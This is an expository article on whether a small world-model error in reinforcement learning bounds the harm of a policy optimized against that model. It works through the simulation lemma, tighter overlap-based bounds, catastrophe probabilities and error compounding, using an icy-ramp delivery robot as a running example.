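# Does a small world-model error bound the harm an optimized policy can cause?

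## What the question asks

A world model gives, for each situation and action, the probability of every situation that could come next. Engineers use world models in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error, because some trials are too slow or too dangerous to run for real. They fit the model to recorded data or write it by hand, search for a way of acting that does well in the model, and deploy what they find. No model of a real environment is exact, so the safety of the result depends on how much harm the model's error can cause.

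Suppose a delivery robot works on a site of 500 map squares, with four possible moves from each square, which makes 2,000 combinations of square and move. Its world model is exactly right about all of them except driving up one ramp, where a leaking gutter leaves ice. The model predicts that the robot will reach the top with probability 0.99 and slide into the road with probability 0.01, but the real probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30. The engineers fitted the model, a neural network, to 100,000 logged steps, only ten of them on this ramp, so it predicts much the same odds there as on the dry ramps elsewhere. A slower route round the back of the building ends in the road on 2% of trips, both in the model and in reality.

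### States, policies and harm

Such a problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the map squares and the road), a set of actions, a starting state, a score for each step, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action, an assumption that *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) includes in its definition. If the ramp freezes only on cold nights, the state has to include the temperature, or no single transition rule describes the ramp. The world model is a second transition rule, P̂, used in place of P.

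A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. "Take the ramp" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin between the ramp and the back route". Running a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, with a reward at each step. The return is the weighted sum of those rewards, with weight 1 on the first step, γ on the second, γ² on the third, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its average return. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, even though the run never ends. Discounting is equivalent to having the robot break down with probability 1−γ after every step, so that it lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average.

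Harm can be measured the same way, with a cost in place of the reward. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) start from a cost between 0 and 1 at each step and take the expected discounted sum. Harm in this sense can never exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for the robot with γ = 0.99. An upper bound of 100 or more on the robot's harm is therefore vacuous, meaning that it is true but excludes nothing.

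The other common definition is the probability of ever reaching a catastrophic state, here the road. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that limiting this probability is not equivalent to limiting cumulative cost. Suppose each step in the road costs 1, without discounting. A slide off the ramp has probability 0.30 and leaves the robot in the road for one step, while an accident on the back route has probability 0.02 and strands it there for 15 steps. The expected cost is then 0.30 × 1 = 0.3 for the ramp and 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 for the back route. The two routes are equally harmful by cumulative cost, even though the ramp is fifteen times as likely to put the robot in the road.

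The two definitions are connected in one direction. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so a limit on the expected count also limits the probability. This holds only if the count is undiscounted. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to enter the road at step 500, for a single step, has a discounted cost of about 0.007. Reading that figure as the probability of catastrophe would understate the risk by a factor of about 150.

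### How far apart two predictions are

Calling a model error small requires a measure of distance between the model's distribution over next states and the world's. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. On the ramp there are only two outcomes. The event "the robot ends in the road" has probability 0.01 in the model and 0.30 in the world, so the distance is 0.29. The distance also equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes: ½(|0.99 − 0.70| + |0.01 − 0.30|) = 0.29. Total variation distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that have no possible outcomes in common.

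Foster and Rakhlin list a third form of the definition, which connects the distance to harm. Total variation distance is also the largest possible gap between the two distributions' averages of any quantity between 0 and 1. If an engineer scores the harm of each outcome of the drive from 0 to 1, the model's figure for the average score of that one step is off by at most 0.29. This holds however the outcomes are scored, so nobody needs to know in advance which ones are harmful.

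Training rarely works with total variation directly. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, remarks that it is hard to estimate or to minimize, and that the theory instead assumes a model that makes the recorded data as probable as possible. The matching measure of error is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), the expected log ratio of two distributions' probabilities, taken under the first of them. With the world first and natural logarithms, the ramp gives

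KL(world ‖ model) = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.99) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.01) ≈ 0.78.

Nearly all of this comes from the slides, which happen thirty times as often as the model predicts. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and with the model first it is about 0.31. If the model gave sliding no probability, the divergence with the world first would be infinite, but the total variation distance would be only 0.30.

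Pinsker's inequality leads from one measure to the other:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

For the ramp, the right-hand side is √(0.78/2) ≈ 0.62, a correct but loose bound on the true total variation of 0.29. With the model first, it is 0.39, which is also correct because total variation does not depend on the order. The inequality is vacuous once the divergence reaches 2, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes in an appendix, because √(2/2) = 1 and total variation is never larger than 1. The same appendix also lists the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), which stays below 1 for every finite divergence. At KL = 2 it gives 0.93, which excludes very little.

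### Small error, in three senses

The distance of 0.29 is for one state and one action. To measure the error of the whole model, we have to combine 2,000 such distances, and "the model error is small" can mean quite different things depending on how we combine them.

In the strictest sense, a small error is small everywhere. The uniform model error, δ, is the largest total variation distance over all states and actions. For the robot, δ = 0.29, and the 1,999 perfect predictions don't lower it. On a site of 500 squares, the engineers could in principle measure δ by having the robot try every move from every square many times. They couldn't do this for a robot that steers by camera images, because it will never see most of its possible states. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, concede that a maximum over all states and actions is hard to achieve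 in practice and hard even to assess.

Training controls the model's average error over the data. The usual objective, in the form that Luo and colleagues give, is the KL divergence from world to model, averaged over the states and actions that the data-collecting policy visited. The ramp makes up ten of the robot's 100,000 logged steps, so the average total variation distance over the data is 0.0001 × 0.29 = 0.000029. By this measure the model is very accurate. Even this average is hard to observe. From held-out logs, engineers can compute the log loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened next. When the world is random, even a perfect model has a log loss above zero. On the ramp, a perfect model would have a log loss of 0.61, and the robot's model has 1.39. Only the difference, 0.78, comes from the model's error, and the logs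 do not include the 0.61 needed to calculate it.

The error can also be small on average over the states that the chosen policy visits. If the robot takes the ramp, it spends about one step in twenty of each trip driving up it, so the average is about 0.05 × 0.29 = 0.0145, five hundred times the average over the data. If it goes round the back, the average is exactly zero. The average therefore depends on the policy, and a figure from the logs need not be close to the average for any policy. Jiang weights states by how often the policy reaches them in the real world, while a version in Foster and Rakhlin uses how often it reaches them in the model. Both versions require knowing what the real world does in those states. The direct way to learn that is to run the policy, but the safety claim was supposed to justify running it.

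The uniform error is at least as large as either average, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. Either average can be larger than the other.

### Policies fixed in advance and policies chosen with the model

Engineers can use a world model to estimate how much harm an existing policy would cause, or to help them find a policy. Jiang distinguishes these tasks as off-policy evaluation and planning, and mostly discusses evaluation because planning raises issues of optimism and pessimism that evaluation avoids. Planning can be as simple as training twenty policies by any method and deploying the one that causes the least harm in the model's simulations.

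Ordinary statistics provides the clearest illustration of why the difference matters. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares learning to picking an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one trial shot. Any one archer's shot is a fair sample of that archer's skill, but the best shot of the day is not, because luck helped decide who won. In Seldin's formal version, a prediction rule's measured error is an unbiased estimate of its true error if the rule is independent of the data, but generally not if someone used the same data to select the rule.

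The argument carries over to policies by analogy. Suppose a hundred routes each have a true risk of 10%, and engineers estimate each risk by counting accidents in 20 logged trips. Each estimate is unbiased. But a route with a 10% risk gets through 20 trips without an accident about 12% of the time, so around a dozen of the hundred will have no logged accidents, and a search for the safest route will return one of these, with an estimated risk of zero and a true risk of 10%.

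By Seldin's bounds, with 1,000 independent test cases and losses between 0 and 1, the true loss of a fixed rule exceeds its measured loss by at most 0.039, with 95% confidence. For a guarantee that covers whichever rule someone picks out of a million, the margin rises to 0.092. This increase is surprisingly small because the margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. But there can be enough policies to make the margin large. With four moves on each of 500 squares, there are 4^500 deterministic policies. The margin for that many would be 0.59, and the test would take 1,000 real trips with each policy. This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, since measured losses tend to be too low for similar candidates at the same time, and Seldin stresses that the richness of the set matters more than its size.

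The icy ramp is a worse case than the archers. Their luck is random and averages out over more shots, but the model's mistake about the ramp is the same in every simulation. If the company had settled on the ramp before anyone built a model, the prediction would still be 1% and the truth 30%. Optimizing against the model makes it more likely that the chosen policy depends on such a mistake. Few of the routes a person might draw up without looking at the model need go near this ramp. A search for the route with the least predicted harm picks it because the model predicts 1% for the ramp and 2% for the back route, and the ramp ranks first only because the model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds its definition of model exploitation on this kind of reversal, in which the model ranks one policy above another and their true order is the opposite.

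*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) describes simulation lemmas as theorems that limit the error in a policy's predicted value when the model is accurate only to a stated precision. Whether they also limit the harm that an optimized policy can cause depends on two distinctions that the ramp illustrates: which states and actions the stated precision covers, and whether the engineers chose the policy before consulting the model or used the model to choose it.

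## The simulation lemma, a bound that holds for every policy

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the simulation lemma as one step in the analysis of a learning algorithm. The algorithm explores an unknown environment and counts what follows each action. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough, it treats that state as known. It then plans in a model of the known states, with all other states merged into one. Each plan either achieves close to the best possible return or has a fair chance of reaching an unknown state. This only works if a policy's return in the estimated model is close to its real return, and the lemma gives a level of model accuracy that is enough to ensure this.

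Kearns and Singh measured accuracy one transition probability at a time. Suppose every probability and every average payoff in the model is within α of the true one. Then the model's estimate of every policy's discounted return is within ε of the true value if α is at most a constant times (ε/(NTG))². Here N is the number of states, T is the effective horizon times a logarithmic factor, and G is the largest return possible in T steps. The number of states matters because many small errors can add up. On the robot's site of 500 squares, a model could make 250 of the probabilities 0.001 too high and the other 250 0.001 too low, and the total variation distance would be 0.25. Later versions of the lemma compare whole distributions, so their bounds don't depend on N. The version below does this with the uniform model error δ.

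### The recursive proof

Assume that the model and the world share the same states, actions and costs, that every cost lies between 0 and 1, and that the engineers know the costs exactly. Fix any policy. Let V(s) be its expected discounted harm in the world, starting from state s, and let V̂(s) be the harm that the model predicts. If the uniform model error is δ, then for every state

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γδ/(1−γ)².

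Lobel and Parr, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reproduce the usual proof, which works backwards from the next step. The harm from a state is the cost paid there plus γ times the average harm from the next state:

V(s) = c(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = c(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′).

The sums run over all next states s′. If the policy mixes several actions, c, P and P̂ are averages over those actions, and the distance between the averaged P and P̂ is still at most δ.

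Now subtract the second line from the first. The costs cancel. Adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′) splits what remains into two parts:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The first sum is the damage from mispredicting this one step, if the model were right about everything afterwards. Since harm lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), a total variation distance of δ can make this sum at most γδ/(1−γ). The second sum is the error inherited from later steps. It is an average of gaps between V and V̂, so it cannot exceed the largest gap over all states. Call that largest gap G. Then

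G ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γG,

and moving γG to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma.

The denominator is squared because the model can err on about 1/(1−γ) steps, and each error can add as much as 1/(1−γ) to the cost of later steps. If the engineers also misjudge the cost of each step by up to ε_c, the bound grows by ε_c/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in every cost adds at most 1 to a total that can reach 100.

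Textbook versions differ by a factor of two. In the University of Washington lecture *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, Jamieson multiplies the L1 distance, which is 2δ, by the largest possible value. The resulting bound is twice as large because it doesn't use the fact that values cannot be negative. Jamieson also states the lemma as an exact identity, by unrolling the inherited error step by step instead of bounding it. The gap is then a discounted sum of the one-step damage [P − P̂]V along the trajectories that the policy would follow in the model. Foster and Rakhlin prove the corresponding identity for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

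The identity shows how loose the lemma's bound can be. Suppose the delivery robot stands at the foot of the icy ramp, and a slide into the road causes 1 unit of harm, once. The sum then has a single non-zero term, (0.30 − 0.01) × 1, so the gap is about 0.29. On the back route every term is zero, and the prediction is exactly right. The lemma assumes the worst about both where the policy goes and how much harm a mistake there would cause. For δ = 0.29 and γ = 0.99, it gives a bound of 2,871 on a harm that can never exceed 100. Bounds that use an average error in place of δ are meant to be tighter, but they require specifying which states the average covers.

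The proof above covers policies that depend only on the current state. Many deployed systems have memory, so they may act differently the second time they reach the same state. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma to policies that depend on the whole history by applying the same recursion to histories instead of states. The extension still requires the environment to be Markov.

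### A tight bound from the overlap of distributions

The recursion charges a fresh δ at every step. After t steps it allows the predicted and real distributions over states to be tδ apart, and for a long enough run tδ is more than 1, although no two distributions can differ by more than 1. Adding up these allowances with their discount weights gives

Σ γᵗ · tδ = γδ/(1−γ)²,

which is exactly the old bound. Its looseness comes from counting more than the whole of the probability as mispredicted.

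Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum over all outcomes of the smaller of the two probabilities. The overlap equals one minus the total variation distance. On the ramp it is 0.70 + 0.01 = 0.71, which is 1 − 0.29.

Before the first step, model and world agree on where the robot is, so the overlap is 1. Suppose that after t steps they still share some amount of probability, spread over various states. From each of those states, the model's next-step distribution and the world's have an overlap of at least 1−δ, so at least that fraction of the shared probability stays shared. In symbols, with m(s) as the smaller of the two probabilities of being in state s after t steps,

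overlap after t+1 steps ≥ Σ m(s) · Σ min(P(s′|s), P̂(s′|s)) ≥ (1−δ) · overlap after t steps.

The outer sum runs over present states and the inner one over next states. (The last line of the published derivation has a maximum over states where the argument needs the minimum, but this doesn't affect the result.) After t steps the overlap is therefore at least (1−δ)ᵗ. The two distributions may also regain some overlap by chance. The argument ignores this, which can only make the bound larger than necessary.

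Costs lie between 0 and 1, so the expected cost at step t differs between model and world by at most 1−(1−δ)ᵗ. Adding these differences up with their discount weights gives the improved lemma:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)).

Lobel and Parr write the transition error as an L1 distance, ε_T, which is twice the total variation distance δ, so their formula contains ε_T/2. Putting δ in place of ε_T roughly halves the bound when the error is small. For δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this mistake gives 4.7 instead of 9.0.

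With γ = 0.99, the worst possible total is 100, and the two bounds compare as follows.

| Uniform model error δ | Old bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.29 (the robot's model) | 2,871 | 97 |

For very small errors the old and new bounds hardly differ, and Lobel and Parr show that the old bound is the best possible linear approximation to theirs. At δ = 0.01 the old bound is nearly vacuous, while the new, tight bound still excludes half the range. It never becomes strictly vacuous, but a bound of 97 out of 100 doesn't help someone operating a robot near a road.

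Dividing the tight bound by the worst possible total gives γδ/(1−γ+γδ). The harm is at most a small fraction of that total when δ is much smaller than 1−γ, but it can reach about half when δ is about 1−γ. With an effective horizon of a hundred steps, 1−γ is 0.01, so one wrong prediction in a hundred is enough to allow about half of the worst possible harm.

This bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give a two-state example in which the gap equals the bound. One state gives a reward forever and the other gives none. If we swap the model and the world and treat the lost reward as a cost, the example can describe an accident. A robot is parked on a ledge, where the cost is 0. The model predicts that it will stay there forever, but in reality it slips off with probability δ at every step and then lies in the road forever at a cost of 1 per step. The one-step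 error is δ on the ledge and zero in the road, and the predicted harm is 0. The robot has fallen by step t with probability 1−(1−δ)ᵗ, so the true harm adds up to exactly the tight bound, which is 9.0 for δ = 0.001.

A better planning method wouldn't help in the same example either, because the robot just sits there and has nothing to choose. A model that is off by one part in a thousand can miss 9% of the worst possible harm before any search for a policy begins.

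The same argument works for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Over H steps with costs between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr's bound becomes H − (1−(1−δ)ᴴ)/δ, and the old bound is δH(H−1)/2. For δ = 0.001, the two are close at 100 steps, at 4.8 and 4.95. At 1,000 steps they are 368 and about 500, out of a possible 1,000.

### The probability of a catastrophe within T steps

When harm is the probability of ever reaching a catastrophic state, the comparison has to cover whole trajectories, not just the robot's position at step T, because the robot may have entered the road and been moved out of it before then.

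The overlap argument carries over with little change. A trajectory's probability is a product of one-step probabilities, and at each step the model and the world share at least a fraction 1−δ of the probability that they shared before. After T steps, the two distributions over trajectories still have an overlap of at least (1−δ)ᵀ. The probability of any event that depends on the first T steps therefore differs between them by at most

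1 − (1−δ)ᵀ.

"The robot enters the road at some point" is such an event. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this bound for formal verification, where engineers check a simplified model of a system and want the result to hold for the original. In their theorem, the two systems can have different state spaces, as long as one can match the other's moves to within ε at each step. They also show that the bound is tight. They prove it for systems without actions and note that it extends to Markov decision processes by requiring it for every policy.

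With δ = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 63%. If the model predicts a 1% chance of ending up in the road within those 1,000 steps, the true chance could be as high as 64%. To keep the difference within one percentage point, δ would have to be about 0.00001. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a paper on world models for machine-learning agents, uses a simpler bound, min{1, Hε}, for H steps and one-step error ε. The two bounds agree closely over short runs, but at an error of 0.001 and 1,000 steps the simpler one is 1, which doesn't rule out any difference between the predicted and true chances.

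Bian and Abate also interpret the bound as a limit on how well an observer can tell the model from the real system. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose between the two, runs the one chosen, and shows the observer the trajectory. The best possible observer guesses the source correctly with probability ½ + ½·TV, where TV is the distance between the two distributions over trajectories. With δ = 0.001, an observer who sees 100 steps can be right at most 55% of the time. After 1,000 steps the limit is 82%. A model can therefore pass a short side-by-side comparison and still be badly wrong about a long deployment.

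Without a time limit, the bound disappears. For any δ above zero, however small, the robot on the ledge eventually falls with probability 1, while the probability is 0 in the model. In *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) construct a related example where the gap in the probability of ever reaching a goal state is exactly 1−(1−ε)ⁿ⁺¹, the probability of at least one error in n+1 independent chances. A claim that a system will "never" cause a catastrophe therefore needs more than a small uniform error. It also needs a stated number of steps or some further fact about the environment, such as a state from which the catastrophe is impossible.

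Foster and Rakhlin also use the distance between trajectories to bound ordinary cumulative harm. If the total over a run lies between 0 and 1, its average differs between model and world by at most that distance. This bound is convenient but loose when harm builds up gradually. Over 1,000 steps with δ = 0.001, it allows a gap of 632 out of 1,000, while the step-by-step sum allows 368. The sum is smaller because it accounts for how little the model has drifted early in the run.

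### Why choosing the policy does not break the bound

The selection effect in the archery example does not weaken the uniform bound, because the bound's proof assumes nothing about where the policy came from. Given δ, the inequality holds for all policies at once, including the one a search returns and even one an adversary designed to exploit the model's errors. The bound needs no margin for the number of candidates, even with 4⁵⁰⁰ of them, because the argument does not depend on chance once δ is fixed.

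Chance now enters through the measurement of δ. Jamieson calculates how many trials are needed in the most favorable setting, where a learner can try any action in any state any number of times. Leaving out constants and logarithms, guaranteeing that every policy's value is accurate to within ε takes |S|²|A|/((1−γ)⁴ε²) trials, for |S| states and |A| actions. For the robot's 500 squares and four moves, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 on a value scale of 100, that is 10¹⁴ trials. Guaranteeing only that the planned policy is close to the best takes |S||A|/((1−γ)³ε²), or about two billion.

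Jamieson also warns against trying to save data by applying a standard statistical inequality directly to the policy that the planner returned, because that policy depends on the same samples as the model. The guarantee that needs fewer samples instead applies the inequality to the value function of the truly optimal policy, which does not depend on the samples. The guarantee that needs more samples requires an accurate estimate of every next-state distribution, and then holds for any policy.

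What this means for harm takes one line. Let G be the bound on the gap, from either version of the lemma. For the deployed policy π̂,

true harm of π̂ ≤ predicted harm of π̂ + G.

If δ = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and the model predicts a harm of 3, the true harm is at most 12. The engineers can calculate the first term by running the policy in the model, and the second from δ. The lemma applies to every cost function with values between 0 and 1, so the inequality limits accidents even if the planner searches for the fastest deliveries and ignores accidents.

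A different question is how much worse π̂ does than the best available policy, π\*. Suppose now that the planner did choose π̂ to minimize predicted harm. Then

true harm of π̂ ≤ predicted harm of π̂ + G ≤ predicted harm of π\* + G ≤ true harm of π\* + 2G.

The first and last steps use the lemma, once for each policy. The middle step holds because π̂ scores at least as well as π\* in the model. The two gaps allow for π̂ looking better in the model than it is and π\* looking worse. Lobel and Parr make this argument for rewards, and *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same three-way split for policies optimized in an inaccurate simulator. If the search stops short of the model's optimum, the shortfall is added to the two gaps.

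The icy ramp meets the one-gap bound with equality, because its true risk of 0.30 is exactly the predicted 0.01 plus the error of 0.29. Its loss against the back route is only 0.28, far below two gaps (0.58), because the model is right about the back route. A loss near two gaps needs errors in opposite directions. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 0.29 for one route and 0.30 for another, and the true risks are 0.58 and 0.01. The planner picks the first and loses 0.57, just under two gaps. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* notes that, in a choice among candidates, the model's errors cannot change the winner if the best candidate leads the runner-up by more than two gaps.

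The one-gap inequality matters more for a safety claim because it limits the harm itself. The two-gap inequality limits only regret, and a policy can be close to the best available and still be dangerous if all the available policies are dangerous.

Optimization can still push the gap up to the bound G. A randomly chosen policy will usually have a gap far smaller than G, but a search that rewards wrong predictions moves toward the policies with the largest gaps. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) treats the largest gap over all policies as the quantity a simulator should minimize. It sets up training as a game in which one player searches for the policy with the largest gap and the other corrects the model. The lemma bounds the gap the first player can find. A uniform bound therefore holds under any amount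 of optimization, but engineers should expect a strong optimizer to come closer to it than their test policies did.

### Harm without a maximum

Every bound so far assumes that a single step costs at most 1. If the largest cost of a single step is C, all the bounds on cumulative harm are multiplied by C. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma in this form, with the largest reward, R_max, as an explicit factor, and so do Dann and colleagues.

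In the ledge example, suppose each step in the road causes harm C. For δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the predicted harm is still 0, but the true harm is 9.0 × C. Increasing C raises the unpredicted harm proportionally without changing the model, its error or the policy. If the harm per step has no upper limit, then no positive δ gives a bound on expected harm. Kearns and Singh assumed upper limits on the mean and variance of payoffs, and remarked that results about finite learning times require this assumption.

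Rescaling does not help. Engineers can always assign the worst imaginable outcome a cost of 1, and the lemma then applies. But if that outcome is the destruction of a city, dented vans might count for only a few billionths. A gap of 9.0 out of 100 is then 9% of the total harm of losing a city at every step, which is far larger than any difference between policies in damage to vans. The bound on the probability of a catastrophe does not depend on C, since a probability cannot exceed 1. However, it does not measure how bad the catastrophe is, and somebody has to decide separately what probability of it would be acceptable.

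## How error grows along a trajectory

The error bound in the simulation lemma grows with the square of the horizon because the model can go wrong at any step, and the lemma assumes that each wrong step makes all the later ones wrong too. Luo and colleagues call this a quadratic compounding error.

How long the damage lasts depends on the environment. The robot that slips off the ledge lies in the road forever, so it loses as much reward as a single mistake can lose. If a van instead brings the robot back each time, and a fall never reduces total reward by more than 10 units, then the values of two possible next states in the recursive proof differ by at most 10 instead of 1/(1−γ). The bound becomes 10γδ/(1−γ), in which the horizon factor 1/(1−γ) appears once instead of twice because recovery limits the loss from each error. For δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.99, compared with 9.9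 from the original lemma.

### When total variation is the wrong measure

All of this assumes that δ is small, which may not be true in a continuous system. Total variation distance ignores how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose a command moves the robot exactly 1 metre and the model predicts 1.001 metres. The event "the robot stops at 1.001 metres" has probability 1 in the model and 0 in the world, so the total variation distance is 1, the same as for a model that is wrong by a kilometre. The tight bound is then 99 out of 100, and the KL divergence is infinite.

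Total variation is less sensitive to small shifts when the world is random. If bumps in the ground scatter the robot's position with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the model includes the same scatter, a 1-millimetre shift gives a total variation distance of only about 0.04. But even that distance allows a gap of 80 out of 100 at γ = 0.99.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses the Wasserstein distance instead. If each distribution is a heap of earth, this is the smallest average distance the earth has to move to turn one heap into the other. For the two point predictions, it is 0.001 metres. On the icy ramp, if a slide ends 10 metres from the top, 0.29 of the probability has to move 10 metres, so the distance is 2.9 metres.

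Wasserstein distance bounds the error in the average of any quantity that changes by at most 1 per metre. It therefore bounds the error in predicted harm when harm rises gradually, as when a vehicle drifts off a path, but not when harm jumps suddenly, as at a kerb. Asadi and colleagues tested how much this matters on randomly generated ten-state problems, each paired with a random model. Wasserstein error was a better guide to the error in predicted value than total variation or KL divergence when neighbouring states had similar rewards, but it had no advantage when rewards were random.

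### A fixed multiplier per step

To follow an error along a trajectory, we need to know what one step does to a difference that already exists. A transition rule has Lipschitz constant L if two states at distance d always lead to next states at most Ld apart. Let e be the distance between the predicted and the real state, and suppose the model's one-step error is at most Δ everywhere. After one more step,

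new e ≤ L·e + Δ.

The term L·e comes from applying the model to two different states, and Δ comes from applying model and world to the same state. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives this argument in a few lines for latent world models, which predict a compressed representation of the state. Starting from no error, n steps lead to at most

Δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

Asadi and colleagues prove this for random transitions too, with Wasserstein distance in place of e. The proof also works with the world's constant, so L can be the smaller of the two.

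Suppose the robot drives along a path without steering, and its state is its sideways distance from the centre line. Each step multiplies this distance by 0.9 on a path with a sunken middle, 1.0 on a flat path, and 1.1 on a path with a raised middle. The robot starts on the centre line and stays there, but the model adds 1 millimetre (0.001 metres) to the distance at every step. The bound is exact in this linear case.

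| Multiplier per step | Error after 10 steps | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 1 cm |
| 1.0 | 1 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.1 | 1.6 cm | 138 m |

A real robot would have left the path long before its error reached the last figure. A one-millimetre error at the start, with no further errors, would grow to 13.8 metres on the raised path and shrink to almost nothing on the sunken one. The flat and raised paths would be hard to tell apart in a ten-step test. Making the model ten times as accurate lets it predict ten times as far on the flat path, but only about 24 steps further on the raised path, because 1.1²⁴ is about 10.

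For costs that rise by at most 1 per metre, adding up the errors with their discount weights gives a bound on the gap in cumulative harm:

γΔ/((1−γ)(1−γL)).

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.91 for the sunken path and 9.9 for the flat one. At L = 1, the formula has the same squared horizon factor as the simulation lemma. On the raised path, γL is 1.089, so the sum diverges and the formula gives no bound. Unlike the simulation lemma, this bound doesn't require a maximum cost, so it covers harm that can grow without limit, as long as the harm grows steadily with distance.

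These results apply to fixed sequences of actions, but a deployed policy reacts to what it observes. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives the same two factors in the denominator for a policy acting in deterministic dynamics. In that case, the multiplier describes the policy and the dynamics together, and it can be very different from the multiplier for the dynamics alone.

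### Stable systems and the linear-quadratic case

In a stable system, the effect of a disturbance dies away. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) uses a strong version of this property, in which a disturbance of size x has an effect of at most Cρᵗx after t steps, with ρ below 1. The disturbance may grow at first, by up to a factor of C, but if an error of the same size occurs at every step, the combined effect is never more than C/(1−ρ) times the size of a single error. With C = 3 and ρ = 0.9, a robot that makes a 1-millimetre error at every step stays within 3 centimetres of where it should be, however long it drives.

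The best-understood example is the linear-quadratic regulator, where the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus random noise, and the cost is quadratic in both. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) shows that if a controller is designed by treating a fitted model as exact, and the model's parameters are off by at most a small enough ε, then the controller's cost exceeds the optimal cost by at most a constant times ε².

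Suppose the robot on the raised path can now steer. Let its next offset be 1.1 times the present one, plus the steering correction, plus noise of variance 1, and let the penalty be the square of the offset plus the square of the correction. The best controller corrects by 0.703 times the offset, which reduces the multiplier from 1.1 to 0.397 and gives an average penalty of 1.774. Engineers whose model has a multiplier of 1.0 would correct by 0.618 times the offset, and their average penalty would be 1.800, which is 1.5% higher. If their model had a multiplier of 1.09, the penalty would be only 0.014% higher. A model error one tenth as large adds about one hundredth as much to the penalty, because the penalty curve is almost flat near the best controller.

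But a safety claim also depends on how well the model predicts the cost of its own controller. The gap between predicted and real harm is roughly proportional to ε, even though the loss against the best controller is proportional to ε². The model with multiplier 1.0 predicts a cost of 1.618, and the true cost is about 11% higher. With multiplier 1.09, the predicted cost is 1.757, and the true cost is about 1% higher.

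The bound also requires ε to be small. If the engineers believed the multiplier was 0.19, they would correct so little that the offset kept growing, and the average cost would be infinite. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) states a version of the quadratic bound that requires the parameter error to be below ‖P‖⁻⁵/256, where P describes the cost of optimal control in the true system. For the raised path that limit is about 0.0002, which is very cautious, since the pattern still holds at 0.1. A bigger problem is that the limit depends on the true system, which the engineers don't know. Mania and colleagues compare their result with an earlier controller that explicitly plans for model error. Its guaranteed loss is proportional to ε, but the guarantee holds for larger errors, and they conclude that this robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate.

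### Bounds that do not grow with the horizon

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, reach a surprising result without assuming stability. In their offline setting, engineers have N logged trajectories and a finite list of M candidate models. They keep every model that explains the logs almost as well as the best one, and choose the policy with the best worst-case value across the models they kept. Leaving out constants, this policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most

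√(C·Var·log(M/p)/N) + C·log(M/p)/N.

Here p is the allowed probability of failure, and Var is the variance of the comparison policy's total reward, which is why the bound is called second-order. C measures how well the logs cover that policy. The number of steps per trajectory, H, does not appear in the bound. In the online setting, where the learner collects its own data, H appears only inside logarithms.

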